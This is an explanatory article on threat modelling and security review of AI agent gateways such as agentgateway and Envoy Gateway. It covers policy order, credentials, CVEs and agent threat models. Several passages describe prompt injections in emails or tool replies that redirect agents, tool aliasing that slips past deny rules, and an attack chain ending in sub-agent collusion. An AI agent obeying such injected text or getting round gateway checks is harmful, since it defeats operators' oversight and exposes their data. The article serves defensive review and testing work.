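# Independent security review and threat modelling of AI agent gateways

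## What an agent gateway does and what an outside review can be

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file, querying a database or opening a ticket. An agent gateway is software that these requests pass through on their way to tools, models or other agents. It authenticates the caller, authorises the request, routes it and logs it. Much of the traffic follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call external tools. The unit of that traffic is the tool call, a structured request by an agent to run a function or reach a service.

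Companies install agent gateways to control their agents, so a flaw in the gateway can undo that control. Outsiders can review a gateway in several ways, each suited to a different question. Judging how useful each kind of review is requires knowing how a gateway handles a request.

### agentgateway, one product of the class

The open-source product agentgateway is a fair example. The networking company Solo.io created it in March 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that August. In the announcement by the Linux Foundation (2025), Justin Cappos, a New York University professor known for his work on secure software updates, called it a "first step" that offered basic role-based access control and a view of what agents do on MCP servers. He said the community does not know how to address many of the problems in this field.

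The project then moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a home for MCP and related projects under the Linux Foundation. The technical committee approved the move on 13 May 2026 and the governing board on 21 May (Sun, 2026, *Designing agentgateway*). Lagonsin (2026) reported it on 5 June in *Agentic AI Foundation adds agentgateway as hosted project*. In September the foundation took in a second gateway, Envoy AI Gateway, which was renamed Agent Router (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026, *Envoy AI Gateway becomes Agent Router and joins AAIF*). The two products overlap heavily, since both check tokens, apply rules to individual tools, route calls and filter the lists of tools that agents receive.

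Before reading any code, a reviewer should know that agentgateway changes fast and that its public figures measure popularity and activity. *A Year In* (Maniak, 2026) marked version 1.0.0 in March 2026, and version 1.4.0 was out by August. Sun counts more than a million downloads a week, though many of these are probably automated. The Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *agentgateway*, shows 1,145 contributors and a "health score" of 82, which is partly based on security and supply chain. A buyer could mistake that score for the result of a security review.

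### The path of a tool call

Suppose a support agent has read a customer's email and needs to open a ticket in the company's issue tracker. The model produces a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and its arguments (a title, a description, perhaps a project). The agent sends this call to the gateway with a token, commonly a JSON Web Token (JWT), which is a signed statement of who the holder is.

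Here the call crosses its first trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parties with different privileges. The gateway must treat everything the agent sends, including the arguments, as untrusted, because the email may have contained a prompt injection, which is text in the data an agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. The token identifies the agent but not what prompted it to make the call.

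agentgateway verifies the token against the issuer's public keys and compares the issuer and the intended audience with its own configuration. By default, according to agentgateway's *Backend authentication*, it then strips the token from the request, so that the upstream (the service to which the gateway forwards the request) never receives it.

The request also has to pass the policy engine, which decides whether to let it through. In agentgateway, an operator writes rules in CEL, a small language for conditions, and a rule can tie a tool to a claim in the token so that only a named user may call it. The gateway leaves forbidden tools out of the lists it returns to the agent. These tool-level rules cannot read the arguments of a call, according to agentgateway's *MCP authorization*. They can permit or forbid opening tickets, but to permit it in only one project, where the project is an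 argument, the operator needs a rule on the route instead. An operator who misses this distinction ends up with a coarser policy than they intended.

The order in which a gateway applies its policies also matters. agentgateway's *Overview* lists connection-level rules first, then the token check, external authorization, the route's authorization rules, rate limits, external processing and transformation, and then the policies for the chosen upstream, which include the MCP rules. External processing and transformation can therefore each alter a request after the route's authorization rules have passed it, so a reviewer should check which rules still apply to the altered request.

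Some operators will want a service outside the gateway to decide whether a call is allowed. A proposal by Kube Agentic Networking, a Kubernetes project, separates identifying the caller from deciding what the caller may do, and lets an external service make that decision. (Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs across many machines.) The connection to that service is another trust boundary, because a forged or missing answer determines whether the call goes through. If no answer comes, the gateway can fail closed, refusing the request, or fail open, letting it through. The default can change between versions. According to agentgateway's *Release notes*, version 1.5 let content through when an outside content filter failed during a streamed reply, but version 1.6 rejects it unless the operator restores the old behaviour.

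The gateway then attaches its own credential for the upstream. This may be a fixed API key, a token from a cloud provider, a new JWT that the gateway signs, or a narrower token that it gets by exchanging the caller's. The gateway makes this exchange only after it has accepted the user (agentgateway, 2026). With a fixed key, the tracker receives the same credential whichever agent made the call, so the gateway's decision may be the only one that depends on which agent is calling. Attaching a key does not check permissions, so a route with a key and no authorization rule forwards every request that reaches it.

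Sensible settings can conflict here. If the token check removes the caller's token from the place where the exchange looks for it, the request fails even though the policy's status still looks healthy. One documented fix is to leave the token in the request, but every later policy can then read it. agentgateway recommends other fixes when only the exchange needs the token, but a hurried operator might still choose this one.

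The request then crosses the boundary between gateway and upstream. If the tracker offers only an ordinary web interface, the gateway has to turn the arguments into parts of a web address, a query string or headers. The danger is parser disagreement, in which two components read the same message differently, so that the gateway checks one thing and the upstream executes another. *Enterprise MCP gateway security in practice with agentgateway* (Guan, 2026) describes several gaps of this general kind that the project has since repaired. Envoy AI Gateway builds a fresh request for every upstream call and by default passes on none of the client's headers, which at least makes it easier to state what crosses the boundary.

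Sessions complicate forwarding because, under the November 2025 version of MCP, a client can continue a session across many requests. The gateway therefore needs session binding, which means tying each session to the identity and upstream it was opened for and checking both on every use. The July 2026 version removes protocol sessions, but agentgateway 1.4.0 supports both versions and handles each request on a separate path according to the version marked on it. Tests therefore need to cover both paths.

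The reply crosses the same boundary in the opposite direction and is also untrusted text. A ticket may quote a stranger's message, which the agent's model will read. The gateway can run guardrails, which filter unwanted content, before it passes the reply on. In agentgateway's CEL rules, the result of a tool call is available only for access logs, so those rules can record a bad reply but cannot block it. The log is also a boundary, because if the operator records arguments and results, anyone who can read the log can read the customer's email.

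Another boundary separates the data plane, which handles live requests, from the control plane, which configures it. agentgateway's control plane can push new routes and policies into a running data plane without a restart, so anyone who can write to the control plane can change the outcome of every step above.

### Why attackers would want it

Anderson (1972) observed in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that concentrating data and control in one shared machine made computers "a uniquely attractive target". An agent gateway creates a similar concentration, since one installation can hold API keys for models and tools, private keys for signing tokens, and client registrations at several authorization servers. Cloud identities reduce the number of stored secrets, but an intruder who can run code inside the gateway could presumably still request tokens in its name.

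The gateway's decisions also bind every agent behind it. Sun argues for centralising because, without a shared layer, each team that runs an MCP server may have to configure authentication, audit logs and rate limits separately. Centralising leaves fewer chances to get something wrong, but a single wrong rule or flaw in the gateway's code then affects every agent. An intruder who controls the gateway can use upstream credentials directly and may be able to alter the record of that use.

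### The reference monitor

Anderson wrote his report for the US Air Force, whose users shared computers but held different security clearances. He worried most about a malicious user with a legitimate account. He proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. He drew the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side and what they might access across the top. The matrix for a gateway has agents as rows and tools as columns.

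He required that the mechanism always be invoked, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". All three requirements apply to agent gateways, though not equally well.

"Always invoked" means, first, that agents cannot bypass the gateway. *agentgateway* (Baeke, 2026) describes an installation in which two agents reach Anthropic's models and their own MCP servers only through agentgateway, which checks each agent's key. If an agent also held its own key to the tracker, and the network allowed a direct connection, it could avoid the gateway's rules. The requirement also applies within the gateway, to every protocol and special case. In version 1.6, for example, a model request whose path has an unrecognised prefix goes to the provider without format conversion, so a reviewer would want to see which guards still run on it. Anderson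 added that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must meet the other two requirements.

Anderson (1972) pointed out in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that tampering can come from a program or a person. A gateway's exposed parts are its policies, stored keys and software. According to agentgateway's *Introduction*, its web interface can edit the configuration file when the gateway runs standalone, but is read-only on Kubernetes. Baeke installs and configures the gateway from a git repository, so anyone who can approve changes to the repository can change the policy. Anderson also worried about trap doors in software that the manufacturer maintained outside the customer's control. Today the same risk lies in the release pipeline, the automated process that builds, signs and publishes software.

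Agent gateways do worst on the requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to analyse. Anderson's example was a Honeywell machine whose operating system ran mostly with the hardware's memory checks suspended, which broke the rule that the check must always run. Even if the operating system itself counted as the checking mechanism, it was far too large to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. By design, agentgateway uses one data plane to carry ordinary web traffic, tool calls, model requests and messages between agents, and to translate between formats. Its designers wrote it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors but does not prevent the gateway from applying the wrong route's policy. Anderson's remedy was to gather the security functions into a small kernel. A reviewer can at least ask which modules make the access decision and whether an auditor could examine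 them separately from the rest.

Anderson noted that the reference monitor concept assumes the system has positively identified every user and that communications are secure. A gateway does much of this identification itself, so a review of the gateway has to cover it. If an injected instruction leads an agent to make a call it is entitled to make, even a perfect reference monitor will not stop the call.

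### Six kinds of outside scrutiny

People use "security review" for at least six different things.

| Kind | Question it answers | What the reviewers work from |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | What does the system protect, against whom, under which assumptions, and what could go wrong? | The design |
| Code audit | Which flaws can experts find in this version of the source code in the time they have? | Source code, usually with testing |
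| Penetration test | Can testers break into this running system within the agreed scope? | A live installation |
| Incident forensics | What happened in this break-in, and what did the intruder reach? | Logs, disk copies, records of key use |
| Compliance attestation | Does the company have the controls it describes, and does it follow them? | Policies, interviews, samples of records |
| Bug bounty | What will outsiders find and report for a reward? | Whatever the programme's rules open to them |

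A vendor's own threat model is useful to reviewers, but it is not outside scrutiny until somebody else has challenged it. Projects and vendors that publish threat models tend to be careful about this difference. Envoy Gateway's *Threat Model*, which covers version 1.0 of a related product, includes a disclaimer that it is not a security audit. Cullis, a vendor that wrote a threat model of its own agent gateway, says that the document does not replace a third-party penetration test and that it will commission one once a first paying customer funds it.

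Scope is the part of a code audit that readers most easily overlook. Istio, a project for securing traffic between services, published an audit of its ztunnel component by the security firm Trail of Bits. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid for the audit, and OSTIF, a non-profit that arranges audits of open-source software, coordinated it. The audit did not cover agentgateway, but a hurried reader might assume it did because agentgateway's developers applied lessons from building ztunnel. No outside audit of agentgateway itself appears to be public, though an unpublished one may exist.

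A penetration test covers the operator's actual rules, network and keys, which source code cannot show. Anderson was sceptical of the "tiger teams" who did this work in his day, because results depended heavily on who was on the team and because repairing the flaws they found gave no assurance that they had found them all. He argued that if a team failed to break in, the security of the system was unknown, though he knew of no team that had failed. The argument also applies to code audits, although an auditor who lists the modules examined and the properties tested gives the reader more information than a failed break-in does.

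Forensic investigators examine a break-in after it happens. If the logs survive, they can establish how the intruder entered and which credentials need replacing, but they have no particular reason to look for unrelated flaws. A compliance attestation assesses the organisation. For SOC 2, the best-known kind, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls for security and related matters, either as designed on a given date or as operated over a period. A company can pass even if its gateway applies the wrong policy to a resumed session, and the value of some SOC 2 reports is disputed. Bug bounties, by contrast, can turn up very specific flaws and have no fixed end, but a year with few findings may mean only that few people looked.

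Findings from any of these may appear in an advisory, a public notice of a vulnerability that lists the affected and repaired versions. A CVE number is a flaw's identifier in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2026-29791 refers to a flaw in agentgateway's translation of tool calls. A CVSS score rates a flaw's technical severity from 0 to 10. Guan reports a score of 8.1 for a different agentgateway flaw. The published base score does not reflect how a particular company has deployed the software.

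## The Envoy Gateway threat model, part by part

A threat model should state what a gateway's designers wanted to protect and what they took for granted, so that a reviewer can decide much faster what to test. Envoy Gateway, which manages the Envoy proxy on Kubernetes, has a long threat model that the Linux Foundation commissioned from ControlPlane, a security consultancy. ControlPlane's *The Envoy Gateway End User Threat Model* (2024) explains that the firm studied ways of deploying the gateway in order to advise its users. The full model is public, and flaws published since then show which of its assumptions held.

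Like an agent gateway, Envoy Gateway has a control plane (its controller) and a data plane (the Envoy proxies that carry traffic). Operators configure it through the Gateway API, a Kubernetes standard with three main kinds of object: a GatewayClass is a template for a group of gateways, a Gateway is a request for a point where traffic can enter, and Routes connect that traffic to services.

### Scope, roles and assumptions

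Envoy Gateway's threat model covers the gateway at version 1.0, the settings of the Kubernetes cluster it runs on, and the programs of the teams that share the cluster. Each team, or tenant, works in its own namespace, a named partition of the cluster. In the example deployment, tenants A and B share one controller and tenant C has its own. The model excludes the underlying cloud machines and storage, components unrelated to Envoy, and the use of the gateway to control outgoing traffic (egress).

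The Envoy Gateway threat model uses four roles from the Gateway API's security model. An infrastructure provider runs the environment, cluster operators administer whole clusters, application administrators look after some namespaces, and application developers configure their own applications. The recommended permissions follow from these roles. Administrators may change Gateways in their own namespaces, while developers may change only Routes. A tester can check this by logging in as a developer and trying to change a Gateway, which should fail.

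The modellers also made six assumptions:

1. The gateway runs on Kubernetes.
2. One operations team maintains the cluster, and several application teams define their own gateways.
3. Tenants trust each other to some degree and "will not act in an overtly hostile manner to each other".
4. Envoy Gateway is the only software that admits outside traffic to the cluster.
5. Container images unrelated to the gateway are secure and come from trusted registries.
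6. The cloud provider is trustworthy and its infrastructure secure.

The assumption about tenants is hard to reconcile with the rest of the document. The modellers count disgruntled developers and administrators among the attackers, and one of their high-priority threats is a co-tenant who misconfigures another team's routes, on purpose or by accident. But no entry covers a tenant who crashes the shared controller. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53719* (2026) describes such a flaw. A tenant with ordinary permissions could submit an incomplete policy, and part of the controller would fail every time it processed that policy, instead of rejecting it and continuing. Envoy Gateway's *v1.8.1* (2026) lists the fix. A test that submits incomplete policies as one tenant and checks that other tenants' changes still take effect would probably have caught the flaw.

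### The data dictionary and the diagrams

A data dictionary lists the data a system holds and how bad it would be if someone read it (confidentiality), altered it (integrity) or made it unavailable (availability). The modellers did not know what business data would pass through a given gateway, so they rated configuration data and credentials by the worst that could happen in a generic deployment.

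| Data | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static configuration, read at startup | Medium | High | Low |
| Dynamic configuration, such as routes | Medium | High | Medium |
| Private keys for encrypted connections | High | High | Medium |
| Certificates | Low | High | Medium |
| Public keys for checking tokens | Low | High | Medium |
| Tokens (JWTs) | High | High | Low |
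| Client ID and secret for the login service | High | High | Medium |
| Password hashes | High | High | Medium |

Every row is rated High for integrity, so that column does not show what to protect first. This may be partly because of how the scale is defined. High means the compromise of source code repositories and gateway deployments, and Medium means routing that fails through misconfiguration. An attacker who replaced the public keys for checking tokens could forge an identity, which does not clearly fit any level of the scale.

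The notes are more useful than the ratings. For example, if the static configuration is unavailable at startup, Envoy Gateway starts with default parameters, and the modellers rated the loss of availability Low. Someone who relies on a startup setting to restrict agents would instead want the gateway to fail closed until it has its configuration. A reviewer can test this by starting the gateway without its configuration file and sending a request that the missing settings would have blocked.

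Data-flow diagrams show how data moves between processes, data stores and outside parties, and mark the trust boundaries. The modellers drew a view of the whole system (level 0) and a more detailed one (level 1). For each arrow that crosses a boundary, a reviewer asks who checks the data and what happens if the check fails.

For the support agent that opens a ticket, a level 0 diagram would need little more than the agent, the gateway, the issue tracker and the operator. A level 1 diagram would split the gateway into the token check, the policy engine, the credential store, the component that rewrites requests, and the log. One diagram is rarely enough because a reader would see only at level 1 that rewriting can happen after authorisation.

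### Who might attack

The internal attackers in Envoy Gateway's threat model are the cluster operator, the application administrator and the application developer. The external ones are vandals, motivated individuals such as activists or thieves, and organised criminals. An appendix lists each attacker's capability, motive and some sample attacks. For instance, vandals use public tools, while organised criminals can write their own exploits and bribe or coerce people.

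The modellers excluded foreign intelligence services, insiders at the cloud company and the infrastructure provider, arguing that the most advanced attackers are hard to stop and that most organisations need a realistic list. The choice is reasonable, but the boundary is unclear because "state-affiliated groups" remain in scope under organised crime.

The table of actors is less help to a tester. All three internal attackers are motivated by personal grievances and money, and the cluster operator also by notoriety. Cilium's *Threat Model*, written for networking software that also runs on Kubernetes, defines attackers by the access they already hold. One of them can run code with direct access to a host's network but lacks full administrative rights. A tester can reproduce that access exactly, but can't tell from a grievance where to start the test. Cilium's approach also suits agents better,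 because an agent that follows an injected instruction has no motive of its own but holds a valid token.

### The 25 threats

Each numbered entry separates the threat (the event) from the risk (the harm that could follow) and adds a recommendation. In EGTM-002, for example, the threat is that someone obtains the proxy's private key from where Kubernetes stores it. The risk is that they can decrypt traffic, and the recommendation is to use short-lived keys and replace them automatically.

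A recount by priority and by the modellers' own categories gives these totals:

| Priority | Container security | Gateway API | Envoy Gateway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Low | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 11 | 6 | 8 | 25 |

The categories group threats by source, whereas STRIDE groups them by kind and MAESTRO by layer of an agent system. The eleven container threats can occur in most software that runs in containers, so they largely apply to an agent gateway on Kubernetes. They include malicious code in the gateway's images, out-of-date images with known flaws, and leaked secrets. The six Gateway API threats apply to any gateway that operators configure through that API. Only eight entries concern the features of Envoy Gateway or its proxy.

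The modellers give no formula for their priorities, and they warn that a company might rank the threats differently. Some rankings would have to change for an agent gateway. Both entries on missing logs are rated Low, although logging is one reason companies buy an agent gateway. Parser disagreement comes up only in passing, under the denial-of-service threat EGTM-018, where the modellers recommend converting web addresses to one standard form. It deserves its own entry, because if a gateway authorises one path and the upstream acts on another, that is an authorisation failure.

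### The wide ClusterRole

EGTM-004, a High threat, concerns the gateway's own permissions. Installing Envoy Gateway from its standard package gives the controller a ClusterRole, a set of permissions that apply across the whole cluster. The controller uses these permissions to manage proxies in several namespaces, but they also let it read secrets (keys and passwords stored in Kubernetes) in namespaces unrelated to the gateway. Anyone who takes over the controller, or is given the role by misconfiguration, can read those secrets too.

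This threat concerns least privilege, the rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs. The modellers recommend granting permissions one namespace at a time, which Envoy Gateway supports. A reviewer can test whether permissions are limited this way by planting a harmless secret in an unrelated namespace and trying to read it with the controller's identity. In an agent gateway, the exposed secrets could include the keys to every upstream service, so the damage could extend well beyond the cluster.

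### Extension policies

EGTM-024, a Medium threat, is that a seemingly minor permission lets developers change Gateways, which their role is not supposed to allow. Envoy Gateway has extra policy objects that control things like authentication and traffic limits, and whoever creates one can attach it to a Gateway. A developer for tenant C who is allowed to create these policies in C's namespace can therefore change the Gateway there without permission to edit it.

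The modellers suggested that an operator either stop developers from creating the policies or move the Gateway to a separate namespace where developers have no permissions. Moving the Gateway worked because a policy could target only objects in its own namespace, a limit that Envoy Gateway's earlier documentation marks as important.

Version 1.8 relaxed that limit. Its release announcement lists support for attaching four kinds of policy across namespaces, three of which appear in EGTM-024. The release notes connect this change with a ReferenceGrant, a record that enables references from one namespace to another. Gateway API's *ReferenceGrant* warns that vulnerabilities can emerge without such a safeguard. The Gateway's namespace presumably still needs to contain a ReferenceGrant, so the advice may hold, but it now depends on who can create one there. Envoy Gateway's current documentation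 still carries the threat model written for version 1.0. A reviewer should repeat the test on the installed version by creating a policy as a developer, aiming it at a Gateway in another namespace, and checking that the Gateway's behaviour stays the same.

EGTM-024 also omits EnvoyExtensionPolicy, a kind of policy that later proved more dangerous. It can contain a script in Lua, a small programming language. The proxy runs the script, and the controller also runs it to check that it is valid, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22771* (2026). Such scripts could leak the proxy's credentials, which an attacker could use to get every secret the proxy uses, according to *CVE-2026-22771 Detail* (2026) in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Daich (2026) scores the flaw 8.8 out of 10 in *Security releases of Envoy Gateway 1.6.2 and 1.5.7 are now available*.

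The flaw broke the isolation between a user's script and the identity of the program that runs it. Versions 1.5.7 and 1.6.2 fixed it, but five months later the project had to fix another flaw because the validator let submitted scripts read sensitive files in the controller. A useful test runs scripts with a developer's permissions in both places and checks that none can reach a planted credential. These flaws also make the wide ClusterRole a more serious problem, because a script that escapes its limits inside the controller might be able to use the controller's permissions.

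### Why the admin interface has a Low rating

EGTM-021 is the threat that an insider reaches the Envoy proxy's admin interface and changes the proxy's global configuration or shuts it down. It has a Low priority because the proxy, by default, exposes the interface only on localhost, the address a machine uses to reach itself. The threat model calls this "secure by default" and includes the threat only in case an operator exposes the interface by mistake.

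In January 2025, NVD's *CVE-2025-24030 Detail* described a flaw that let a user with access to the cluster run admin commands on the proxies. It affected every version before 1.2.6, including the version the modellers studied. An attacker could stop the proxy or extract its configuration, which might include confidential data. The published workaround limits access to a single metrics endpoint, which suggests that a path meant only for metrics also gave access to the admin commands.

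The Low rating was fair for the design as described, but it depended on a fact that nobody had tested in the code. To test it, someone needs to start from an ordinary program elsewhere in the cluster, request admin functions through every port the proxy opens, and confirm that each request fails. Checking the listening address alone would not have been enough. Any Low rating in a threat model that depends on a default deserves a test like this.

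### What the model leaves to a code audit

The modellers state that they did not perform a security audit, so the threat model can miss flaws in the code. EGTM-012 covers the risk that someone with excessive permissions could write a ReferenceGrant and open a path between two tenants, and it recommends limiting who can write one. GitLab's *CVE-2026-53718* (2026) describes how Envoy Gateway accepted references to another namespace without a grant for certain custom backends. Limiting who can write grants could not have prevented this, because the gateway did not check for one. Version 1.8.1 added the check. A reviewer can test for this flaw by making each supported kind of cross-namespace reference with no grant in place. The gateway should refuse all of them.

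The 25 threats also leave a gap at the boundary between the controller and its proxies, because none covers an unauthorised program that connects to the controller and asks for configuration. In one deployment mode, the controller checked tokens on streaming requests but not on single requests, as described in GitLab's *CVE-2026-53714* (2026). Version 1.8.1 fixed this as well. A tester could have found the flaw by trying every type of request on that channel without a token.

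This second gap was visible in the design, so a threat model could have covered it. Contour, another project that controls Envoy proxies, includes the channel in its threat model because the controller's server holds the names and values of all the secrets relevant to incoming traffic. By default, Contour requires both ends to prove their identity with certificates. Threat models for gateways of the same type can therefore have different gaps, and comparing a few of them before a review takes little effort.

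ControlPlane also drew seven attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into smaller steps and show whether the attacker needs all of them or only one. It describes these paths as speculative and tied to the state of the project at the time of writing. The trees can suggest combinations to test, but they are not evidence that a listed attack works or that an unlisted one fails.

### Rewriting parts of it for agents

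In the illustrative table below, the middle column paraphrases Envoy Gateway's threat model, and the right-hand column adapts the same parts to a gateway whose clients are AI agents.

| Part | Written for Envoy Gateway | Illustration for an agent gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about tenants | Tenants have some trust in each other and are not overtly hostile. | Any agent may send hostile requests with a valid token, because text it has read may have changed its behaviour. This includes two agents of the same team. |
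| Assumption about the route | Envoy Gateway is the only software that admits outside traffic to the cluster. | The gateway is the only way from the agents to tools, models and other agents. The network blocks direct connections, and agents hold no upstream keys. |
| Data dictionary row | Client ID and secret for the login service. Confidentiality High, integrity High, availability Medium. An attacker who has them can impersonate the application. | Credentials that the gateway attaches to outgoing calls. Confidentiality High: a thief can call the upstream directly and avoid the gateway's rules and logs. Integrity High: after a swap, one agent's calls run with another's rights. Availability High if many agents share one credential, otherwise Medium. |

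The new assumption about tenants is harsher than most companies' view of their own staff, but it has little downside, even for an agent that reads only internal documents, where it may seem excessive. Checking an agent that behaves well only adds some delay and a few mistaken refusals, whereas a policy that relies on good behaviour fails if an agent misbehaves, even when nobody has broken into anything.

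The assumption about the route is less certain in practice. Developers often have their own keys for testing, and an agent may run on a laptop that the company's network rules do not cover. A reviewer should check the assumption by searching the agents' environments for upstream keys and trying to connect from each one without the gateway. If either attempt succeeds, the threat model needs a new threat or a narrower claim.

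### Why the egress exclusion matters most

The modellers had good reason to leave out egress, because they studied Envoy Gateway as an edge proxy, which stands between outside callers and a company's own services. An agent gateway mostly works in the opposite direction. Its callers are often the company's own agents, and the upstreams may belong to other companies. If a buyer reused the threat model unchanged, it would cover only the less important half of the traffic.

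The other exclusions are easier to correct. A company that fears foreign intelligence services can add a stronger attacker and reassess the same threats. One that distrusts its infrastructure provider can add that provider as an attacker, although it may find few affordable defences. Even the assumption about friendly tenants mostly affects how seriously to take threats already listed. Adding egress changes what the gateway has to protect and where the untrusted parties are, so it requires new entries in nearly every part of the document.

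The data dictionary has rows for private keys for incoming connections and tokens that identify incoming callers, but none for credentials that the gateway presents to an upstream or for the arguments and results of calls. The threat list also omits three threats that an agent gateway faces in normal use: an agent that sends customer data to a permitted tool, a request that reaches an unapproved destination, and an upstream whose reply contains instructions aimed at the model.

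Envoy's threat model lists the individual extensions that the proxy's developers intend to harden against both untrusted callers and untrusted upstreams, and marks many of them as alpha. According to the threat model, the security team does not officially cover contributed extensions. A reviewer of an agent gateway built on Envoy should therefore list the extensions that handle outgoing calls and check the intended protection of each one. Auditors have examined the proxy's code separately, but an audit that used only hostile callers would provide little evidence about hostile upstreams.

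Some tests for outgoing traffic can use existing methods. A tester can run one fake upstream that returns malformed, oversized or misleading replies, and another that records every header and credential it receives. The tester can then check that a reply to one agent never reaches another, that the gateway sends each credential only to its intended upstream, and that a redirect does not send a call to a destination the policy would have refused.

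## Threat models written for agent software

Three other public threat models were written for agent software, unlike Envoy Gateway's, and each is organised differently. Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* covers a set of libraries and services. The toolkit is the closest of the three systems to an agent gateway because it checks what agents do, including their calls to MCP tools. *OpenClaw Threat Model* (Huang, 2026) covers an agent that people message through WhatsApp, Telegram or Discord and that can run commands on its host computer. The third threat model covers Apache Magpie (2026), a framework of written instructions and tools that open-source maintainers run inside an AI agent to sort security reports, review code and prepare releases.

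The plan affects how easily a reviewer can find a given threat in the document, and whether there is enough detail to test it.

### STRIDE: six kinds of threat

STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat, named after their initials. A modeller draws the system, marks the trust boundaries and checks each boundary for all six. The method is fairly quick. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends setting aside at least two hours for a session and spending the first hour on reaching a shared understanding of the architecture.

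Apache Magpie's maintainers used STRIDE for an earlier model, which covered only the handling of security reports, and they kept it as an appendix. Its entries show what the categories mean for agents:

| Category | What goes wrong | Example from Apache Magpie |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone passes as someone else. | A reporter forges an email's sender to look like a known developer. |
| Tampering | Someone alters data or the result of a process. | A reporter hides a prompt injection in an email to change how the agent classifies the report. |
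| Repudiation | Someone disputes an action and nobody can prove who took it. | An insider closes a report as invalid and later disputes whether the agent or a person did it. |
| Information disclosure | Data reaches someone who should not have it. | An email asks for a confirmation that would include confidential discussion. |
| Denial of service | The system becomes too busy or broken to use. | Thousands of bogus messages use up the agent's budget. |
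| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains rights they should not have. | An email tells the agent to take on a different task and change the public code. |

Microsoft wrote the threat model for its own toolkit. The model lists four trust boundaries, which separate agents from people, other agents, tools and the "platform control plane". Here, that last term covers package registries, release pipelines and audit systems as well as the part of a gateway that configures it. Microsoft rates the boundary between agents and tools as the riskiest for execution.

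Six categories at four boundaries would make 24 combinations, but Microsoft gives one example per category for the whole toolkit, then a short list of threats for each component. A reader can't tell whether anyone considered, for example, a tool that causes a denial of service by returning endless replies.

Tool aliasing is one threat that Microsoft does describe in enough detail to follow. Suppose an operator forbids an agent to use a tool that deletes records. At the boundary between the agent and the tool, the policy engine compares the tool's name with its rules. If somebody has registered the same tool under another name, the rule doesn't match and the call can go through, which amounts to elevation of privilege. Microsoft recommends strict mode, which blocks every tool that the policy does not recognise. It also suggests writing rules as patterns instead of exact names, but a pattern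 won't catch an alias that nobody anticipated.

Microsoft credits this finding to Periculo, which attacked the toolkit from outside. Periculo also found that the toolkit allows every action if no policies are loaded. These configuration findings are the most useful part of the document for a tester, because each one links a specific setting to its outcome. To test for aliasing, a reviewer can register one harmless tool under two names, forbid one name, and call the other.

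Microsoft's mitigations are harder to check because it names the component responsible, such as Agent OS for policy or AgentMesh for identity, but no source file, test or code version. The closest thing to a test is a pair of commands that an operator can run to see whether policies are in force. Microsoft's *Security*, the index to the toolkit's security documents, points to dated audit notes. Release security is covered in the release notes, so a reader who wants to follow the fourth boundary must also read those.

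### MAESTRO: seven layers

MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers, and the modeller looks for threats in each. Huang published his analysis with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, on 20 February 2026. He writes as head of the company DistributedApps.ai, not as an OpenClaw developer. His 39 threats fall into the layers as follows:

| Layer | Threats | Example |
|---|---|---|
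| 1. Foundation models | 5 | A chat message contains a prompt injection. |
| 2. Data operations | 6 | OpenClaw stores login tokens unencrypted. |
| 3. Agent frameworks | 6 | An attacker starts sub-agents with elevated access. |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | 6 | Strangers can reach the control service over the network. |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | 5 | An intruder edits the logs. |
| 6. Security and compliance | 6 | A setting lets anyone message the agent. |
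| 7. Agent ecosystem | 5 | A user installs a malicious plugin. |

Huang rates 11 of these threats Critical. He does not list trust boundaries, and a reviewer cannot infer them from the layers, because two layers can run in the same process with the same privileges and a single layer can contain several boundaries. The reviewer has to work out from the individual entries where data passes between parties.

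Entry DI-001 covers the control service, which OpenClaw calls its gateway. By default, the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine. If an operator changes that setting and leaves out authentication, anyone who can reach the machine over the network can send commands to the agent. The mitigations are the local default, required authentication for any other setting, and an audit command that reports exposed configurations. A reviewer can start the gateway on a network address without a shared secret and check that it refuses commands.

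Huang ties nearly every threat to a file or directory in OpenClaw's source code, which gives a code auditor a much better start than Microsoft's component names. But he doesn't state which version of the code he read, so the files may have changed since. For two threats that involve container isolation, he describes as the control a file that, judging by its name, is a test. A test can show that the developers checked a setting, but it doesn't protect a running installation.

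The mitigations also contradict each other in places. Under tool misuse, Huang writes that the system monitors agents' tool use for anomalies. Two layers later, he lists the lack of such detection as a gap. Many other entries mix what OpenClaw does with what it should do, such as require signatures on skills (the add-on packages that extend the agent). A reviewer would have to separate the two before relying on any of the mitigations.

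The layers are most helpful when an attack passes through several of them. Huang describes one such chain, in which an intruder enters through the exposed control service, reaches the stored sessions, alters the conversation history to manipulate the model, and uses sub-agents to spread further. He rates the last step, collusion between sub-agents, as Low. Someone who worked through the threats by severity might never test that step, even though the chain starts with a Critical threat.

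### The Alpha-Omega rubric: promises and disclaimers

The plan behind Magpie's current model comes from Alpha-Omega, a programme that funds security work in open-source projects. It addresses the burden of evaluating vulnerability reports, which AI has increased because anyone can now have a model scan a codebase and send the results to its maintainers. According to CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), each report can take hours or days to evaluate, and some turn out not to be vulnerabilities under the software's own threat model. For example, a program that already requires full administrative rights is not vulnerable just because its user can take administrative actions.

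Some reports are good, which is a reason to sort them carefully. People from Alpha-Omega used Anthropic's Mythos model to scan two Apache Software Foundation projects, and the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* describes the scans as specific and well reasoned. The foundation also encourages its projects to publish their security assumptions and guarantees.

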